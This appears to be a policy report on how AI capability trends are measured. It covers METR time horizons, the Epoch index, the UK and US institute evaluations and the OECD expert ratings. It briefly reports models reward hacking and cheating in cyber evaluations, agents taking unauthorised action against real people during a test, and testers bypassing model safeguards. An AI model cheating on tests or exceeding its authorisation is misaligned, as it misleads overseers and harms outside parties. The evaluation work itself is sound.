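Both invented models have a one-hour horizon, but someone who wanted a dependable assistant for half-hour jobs would choose the one with b = 2. METR put the horizon of a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a b of about 0.8.

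On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Governments therefore can't use this series to find out when AI will be reliable enough to work unchecked.

### What a two-hour horizon means

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

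The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knew the code. A manager who reads a two-hour time horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much of the AI.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. In other fields, it found that time horizons grew at a similar exponential rate but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to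 differ by several orders of magnitude, so a labour ministry can't assume that the software figure applies to accountants or nurses.

The series also has gaps. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR usually publishes an estimate only once the model is public and the estimate is defensible, so a pause in the chart can reflect a shortage of staff or a difficult test.

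### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

Growth has been faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on when the trend line starts and which version of the tasks METR used. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a new set of tasks. The yearly growth rates are calculated from those doubling times.

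| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (partly old data) | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

These differences matter for planning. If a model has an eight-hour horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 29 hours at the slowest growth rate in the table and almost 140 hours at the fastest.

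Later results were in line with the faster rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

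### The new tasks of January 2026

METR changed its tasks and its testing software at the same time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, a testing program it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

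Instead of converting the old results by formula, METR tested 14 of its 33 models again. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed extensive changes to the software, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but they moved in a pattern:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
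|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper although no model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Readers could mistake this series break for an acceleration in AI progress.

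METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to find out how much of the break came from the software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizon with either program. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 minutes with Inspect. METR concluded that the tasks and random variation explained most of the shifts. It thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

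METR combined the two versions by using the new results where available and the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This is limited confirmation of the earlier estimate, because the three oldest points are identical in both trends. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon, and if they would also have lowered GPT-3.5's, the combined trend understates the growth.

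METR also points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval reflects how much the result might change with an entirely different set of tasks. Since 155 of the new version's 228 tasks come from the old set, a shift of 34 days is large.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Anyone following the series therefore needs to download all the current estimates each time, because adding the newest figure to a saved copy of the chart would mix estimates made with different methods.

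### When the tasks are too short

If a model solved every task, any sufficiently large horizon would fit the data, and the newest models come close to solving them all. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. The model's estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is much further from the estimate than the bottom because many shorter tasks help rule out a very low horizon, while only a few long tasks help rule out a very high one. The two ends are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023, so a minister could not tell from this evidence whether the model was on trend or a year ahead.

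The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Timing several experts on a week-long project is expensive, and the average excludes those who fail.

For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) instead used five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers can learn a lot about one model from such an evaluation, but the results from five tasks don't add a new point to the old chart.

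METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

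Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Without an automatic score, each round of testing needs expert graders who apply the same standard as those in earlier rounds. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said a fuller picture would require much more work.

### How far the human times can be trusted

METR fits its curve as if the time each task takes a human were known exactly, though that figure may be based on one or two people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

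The horizons themselves were much less stable. If the people METR timed had been systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. People who give up or run out of time would often have needed longer than those who finish, so averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The error METR acknowledges has the opposite effect, because people unfamiliar with a project take longer than its regular staff.

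Such errors don't affect the doubling time if they change every task's human time by the same factor. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would also double, and the number of days between doublings would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Only METR could check this. For now, the claim that horizons double every few months has better support than the claim that a particular model can do a particular number of hours' work.

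### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

METR's method also assumes that the difficulty of tasks for AI increases linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. One of their two statistical models used the spline in a regression much like METR's. The other, a form of item response theory, also gave each task its own difficulty. It used a single constant for all the AI models to set how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. The spline gives the average difficulty of tasks that take humans a given time, but individual tasks and whole families of related tasks can be easier or harder than that average. METR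 has 79 such families.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was therefore not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model needs only a little more ability to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but much more to extend it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both look equally impressive on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases.

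Nguyen and Fithian checked their methods by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting each method to four of them and predicting the results on the fifth. Both of their methods predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual AI models the difference was too uncertain to establish. The improvement came mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest models, so the new estimates change the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

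Repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they appear to. If attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but in the data this happened in 83%. A model that has failed a task twice will probably fail it again, so METR can reduce its uncertainty much more by adding tasks than by adding attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into hours. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The rescaled abilities matched METR's figures more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of ability on its tasks, even where its label in minutes is misleading.

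Nguyen and Fithian set aside several objections that other critics have raised by assuming that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe a model's ability, and that human time is a meaningful and accurately measured property of a task. They accept that human time predicts AI success well in software but cite cases where it does not. METR itself found a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. In those fields, a time horizon would be a poor guide to which jobs AI could do.

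Another critic they cite, Jonas Moss, argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth trajectories. In response to questions about the shape of the trend, METR says an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. That comparison used models released up to March 2025, before much of the recent rapid growth, so it doesn't rule out a trend that has since become steeper than exponential.

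METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic charts alongside the horizons. One of these shows each new model's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and 16 hours. This may be the more useful chart for governments because it shows how reliable AI has become at tasks of a given length.

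### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human times. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues (2025) placed AI models and benchmarks on one scale. They described a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the published scores.

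Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark A and scored 50%, and a new model was tested only on benchmark B and scored 73%. A third model scored 88% on A and 27% on B. If s is 1 and the difficulty of A is 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the third model's is 2. Because the third model scored only 27% on B, the difficulty of B must be 3. The new model's score of 73% on B then puts its capability at 4, four units above the old model's.

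The shared model is the anchor item, so a contaminated score would distort this invented chain. Real data contain many such overlaps, so a single contaminated score would matter less. Scores near the top of a benchmark provide a weaker link because small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. With s at 1, a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7 units of capability, compared with only 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%.

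Epoch AI set the scale by assigning arbitrary scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. Readers can interpret a gap in scores only by comparing it with the gap between known models. For example, a 20-point gap is the same as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has the equal units needed to say how fast AI is improving. Nobody has shown that one more point on an AI scale is always the same amount of improvement, the way one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Benchmarks may be good enough to rank models without showing whether one advance was twice as large as another. The objection also applies to METR's time horizons, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates.

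A change of pace that appears in both series is better evidence than a change in only one. Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024, and METR's doubling time is also shorter for models released since 2024 than over longer periods. However, both series rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

The most recent evidence of this kind covers only one company. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR also estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D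 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate, and it may not hold for other developers.

### Converting points into hours

Officials can explain METR's result to a minister in one sentence, since everyone knows what an hour of work is. But the result covers a narrow range of work, takes weeks to produce for each model, and becomes unreliable when the test has no tasks hard enough for the model. The ECI covers more subjects, and Epoch AI can extend it by adding benchmarks that other people have written. However, a minister cannot tell from a ten-point rise what AI can now do.

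Nguyen and Fithian's analysis shows how the ECI and METR's time horizons are related. An analyst can first estimate the abilities of models and the difficulties of tasks, and then find how long tasks of each difficulty take humans. The ECI includes only the first step. Some forecasters have added the second by matching ECI scores to METR's horizons for models that have both, and then using newer ECI scores to infer horizons that METR has not measured.

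*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such inferred horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). At 80% success, the gaps for the same models were smaller, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

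Part of the gap may come from the conversion. A horizon of 26.7 hours is well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own measurements unreliable, so the calculation relies on a relationship that nobody has tested in that range. The company data could also make models look too weak. For instance, if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees assigned were impossible, no model could reach 80% success. Naam considers this objection and still concludes that the charts are badly misleading.

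Either way, the conversion uses performance on tidy tasks to make a claim about ordinary work, which neither series measures. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. Governments can use the two series to judge whether AI is advancing faster than before, but they have little basis for converting an ECI score into hours of a civil servant's time until someone tests the same models on both kinds of work using a common method.

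## Test series run by government institutes

The UK and the US each have a government institute that tests frontier models and publishes some of the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in November 2023. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Developers give AISI access to some models before release, so the government can learn about a dangerous capability before the public can use it. AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). These agencies' secret knowledge of real attacks and weapons helps AISI judge which test results matter.

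A government institute can also advise ministers directly. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

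### The first Frontier AI Trends Report

For two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, drawing on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023.

The tests cover cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, developers' safeguards against misuse, and effects on society such as political persuasion. Some are sets of questions that software can grade. In others, an agent completes a long task on a computer, or researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

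AISI grades cyber tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a data analyst with little knowledge of security. A "practitioner" has three to ten years of professional security experience, and an "expert" has at least ten. The "apprentice" level is between non-expert and practitioner. AISI defines it as less than a year of experience in its summary, but as one to three years in its glossary. The best-known result is about this level, so readers can't be sure how skilled a person the models now match.

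| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

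In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks.

The biology comparison is easy to misread because the lead is relative to the experts' score. The experts scored only 38% on these difficult questions, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology but only 108% above them in chemistry, where they scored 48%, so the same lead represents different amounts of progress in the two subjects. Models are also running out of room to improve on some tests. On questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, which puts them above 80%.

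Some figures in the report come from a single measurement, so they don't show a trend yet. For example, a third of 2,028 UK survey participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. AISI also compared the safeguards of two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get around one system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around the other's. AISI found that safeguards varied widely even among recent models, so a comparison of two systems can't establish how fast the industry is improving.

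### How AISI combined its results

AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task, and its overall score was the average across all tasks. AISI calculated the margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. This treats every task as independent, so the margin of error is too small if AISI's tasks come in related families, as METR's do.

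Many of the charts have a line that tracks the best score so far. The line can never fall, and it tends to be too high because the highest of several scores has often been raised by luck. Suppose five models are equally able and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of four points. The highest score will then average nearly five points above the models' true level. An error of this size can't explain a rise from 10% to 50%, but it could make a new release look like an advance when it isn't.

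Other choices made progress look slower. AISI dated each result by the model's original release, even when it tested a later, possibly better version. This affected some models from before 2025, so the early part of the trend may be too high. AISI also thinks it may have underestimated what models can do, because it didn't always build the best tools for them. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the agent software raised a model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points.

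Outsiders can't reproduce the rise from 10% to 50%. AISI named no models or companies in its results and withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Researchers can use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and check the parts of the report that rely on public data. These include an estimate, based on scores from Artificial Analysis and METR, that open-source models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones.

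### No second edition so far

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of its report, but by late November 2026 its blog listed no second edition. It has instead published updates on single subjects, which are not always comparable with the first report.

In July 2026, for example, AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. This gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI found in its own cyber tests for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier estimate of four to eight months in the Trends Report is not directly comparable, because it measured general capability and used other organisations' data.

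The July tests used the same four levels of difficulty as the Trends Report. AISI could therefore extend its apprentice-level series by publishing the new average for that level and listing any tasks it had changed.

### A doubling time cut from eight months to 4.7

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shortens the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two models released after AISI made the new estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even this faster trend.

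AISI used METR's method. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task each model could complete with an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The later starting date may explain part of the revision. The trend in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, while the new estimate starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. METR's doubling time also becomes shorter when the trend starts later. If progress sped up in late 2024, both of AISI's estimates could be right for their own periods. An official who read them as measurements of the same thing would conclude that the pace had doubled in the three months between their publication. AISI could prevent this by calculating each new doubling time from both starting dates and publishing both results.

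The new estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. This supports the faster pace with outside data, since METR uses different tasks and a slightly different selection of models.

To keep results comparable, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per task. This limit holds back recent models most, because they make better use of a larger budget. In its simulations of attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would still improve beyond that. AISI reported in 2026 that raising token limits also changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. Ministers who are given a doubling time should therefore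 ask which token limit it is based on.

If AISI removed the limit from its cyber series, the models would succeed so often that nobody could calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, so the test can't measure how much longer a task these models could complete. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend.

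The network simulations are harder, but AISI had only two of them in May 2026, too few to estimate a time horizon. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the second simulation in three of ten attempts. Nobody had seen a model complete that simulation before, so an update to an existing model can also extend what the most capable models can do.

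In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was designed to measure. That year AISI also disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations. If the new restrictions make some tasks harder, AISI will need to rerun older models to keep its results comparable over time.

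### The US centre's evaluations

In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its 2026 evaluations are closer to a series because they place models on a common scale. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five domains and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

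The scale uses a method inspired by item response theory. Every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of 3, or a 75% chance, and one 400 points stronger has odds of 9, or a 90% chance.

A gap in points therefore has a fixed meaning, while a gap in months also depends on how fast American models are improving. If they improve by 25 points a month, a Chinese model that is 200 points behind is eight months behind. If they improve by 50 points a month, it is only four months behind, and would seem to have halved the gap even though its disadvantage on each task was the same as before. Officials who follow the lag in months should also look at the points.

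CAISI applied item response theory again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and updated its chart of leading American and Chinese models. The assessment also covers cyber skills, safeguards and the security of agents. As with METR's series, readers should take every model's score from the latest chart. CAISI publishes these evaluations in response to particular model releases, so their timing is irregular.

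The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do when they use AI.

One result in the Trends Report shows why testers need common rules for reporting uplift. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult biology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 5% do, 4.7 times the odds raises the success rate to about 20%, and if 25% do, it raises it to 61%. Two institutes could therefore find the same increase in odds but give their ministers very different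 impressions, unless both also reported the success rates.

NIST is building other instruments that could become series. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

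### Joint tests

The British and American institutes have jointly tested several models. AISI lists joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed leading closed American models on cyber skills.

A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a joint exercise on agents in July 2025 to improve testing methods. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In 2026 the network published points of consensus and open questions about evaluation, and met in Seoul to continue work on international best practice.

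Tests of different models on different subjects don't show a trend. They are mainly useful to a series for measuring how much the tester affects the result. If two institutes give the same model the same tasks and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how they run the test. The institutes can then change one setting at a time until they find the cause.

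When institutes don't share a test, it is hard to tell whether they disagree or just measured different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while AISI included it among models four to seven months behind. Both could be right, because CAISI tested five domains and AISI tested only cyber skills. The institutes might also have used different tools, budgets or comparison models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes, including in the US, already use AISI's Inspect software. Sharing software removes one possible cause of disagreement, but each institute still has to choose the tasks and settings.

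### Access that others can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation could change this.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The US government then reversed its position, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

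A 17-day gap does little harm to a series that covers three years, but a missing model can do more. If the strongest model is absent, a chart of the best score so far stays flat, and readers may think progress has stalled. AISI can usually fill the gap after release, when it can use the model like any other customer, and it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. Testing after release is too late to give the government early warning.

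AISI tries to make cooperation worthwhile for developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute its expertise to industry-wide standards. AISI's findings also help developers strengthen their safeguards. These benefits may be enough to keep companies willing to cooperate, but the White House's request shows that their willingness isn't always decisive.

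### Independence from ministers

The UK government describes AISI's work as independent testing. AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to report favourable results, although it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI's independence from ministers is more doubtful, because the government hopes to benefit from AI and presents the Trends Report as "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible development.

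Ministers can also influence which results the public sees. Burnham told the committee that he would publish AISI's letter that afternoon, which suggests the decision was his. He might have kept a less convenient letter private. A fixed publication date for each edition of the Trends Report would make it harder to delay bad news.

AISI has published findings that embarrass companies and itself. It reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, and it disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests. This is some evidence that it can report freely, though nobody outside AISI knows what it has left out.

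CAISI has a different conflict of interest. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has published critical evaluations of Chinese companies that compete with American ones. The findings may well be correct, and AISI also found that Chinese models trailed the frontier. But the size of the lag matters for trade and security policy, so it would be useful for an institute from a third country to run the same tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

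### Results that outsiders have to take on trust

Outsiders can't search AISI's secret tests for faulty tasks. AISI says that publishing the details of high-risk tasks could help people misuse AI. To make the rest of its work more open, it has published its error calculations, the Inspect software and, since June 2026, parts of its other research tools. Other researchers can use these to examine how AISI tests models, but not to verify a particular score.

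METR's results support AISI's estimate of the pace, but they can't confirm that models succeed on half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. AISI could check this by giving the tasks to another government institute in confidence and publishing both sets of scores.

The US government has kept even its testing procedure secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be security reasons for withholding parts of the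 framework, but the risk of misuse is a stronger reason to hide dangerous test questions than to hide the procedure. If the procedure stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government tested two models in the same way.

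## The OECD's capability scales rated by experts

The OECD has made the fullest attempt so far by an intergovernmental body to build a measure of AI capability. It rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, from language to handling objects. The definitions of its levels are public, whereas AISI keeps many of its test questions secret. The ratings come from a project on AI and the future of skills, whose staff want governments to use measures of AI much as they use figures for growth, inflation and unemployment. In *Overview*, an introduction to the project's methods, Staneva adds that such a measure must be repeatable, which requires standardised instruments, an institution behind them and an established way of consulting experts. The project's early studies showed how difficult this is.

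### Computer scientists and the adult skills test

In 2016 the OECD ran a pilot study with its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. It asked computer scientists which of the test's questions AI could answer, rather than giving the test to AI systems. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe the method in a history of the project's expert studies. A core group of 10 to 15 experts met for two days, discussed 113 questions and answered Yes, No or Maybe for each. Often there was no ready-made system to judge, so the experts imagined what a team could build from existing techniques in one year with $1 million.

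The experts also predicted what AI would be able to answer five years later. They felt more confident about this than about predicting 10 to 20 years ahead, because they could link it to research already under way. In discussion, they agreed that the main obstacles were AI's difficulty with questions that combined different kinds of material, such as text and pictures, and the risk of overfitting. A system built for the test would probably do well on those questions without having the wider skill.

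The OECD repeated the study in December 2021 with a modified Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. This lets them learn from one another without one forceful person swaying the rest. The OECD added a three-hour online meeting because no expert could know every relevant AI system. At the meeting, experts often explained how they would now change their ratings, but none of them went back to the questionnaire and changed them. The numerical results therefore reflect what the experts thought before the discussion.

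Experts agreed more about the literacy questions than they had in 2016, but not about the numeracy questions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low across the OECD's studies. Staneva explains that the numeracy questions required varied skills, such as reading tables and interpreting graphs. Some experts judged whether a single system could do all of this, while others imagined a separate system for each kind of question. In their written reasons and the discussion, they largely agreed about what AI could do. In September 2022, four specialists rated the numeracy questions again under new instructions. Clearer instructions helped experts understand the task, but none of the OECD's studies produced a consensus in the ratings.

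Such disagreement means that a trend can shift just because the panel changes. Suppose the OECD counts a question as answerable when most of 13 experts say Yes, and seven of them do. If an expert who says No replaces one of the seven in the next wave, AI will seem to have lost the ability to answer that question.

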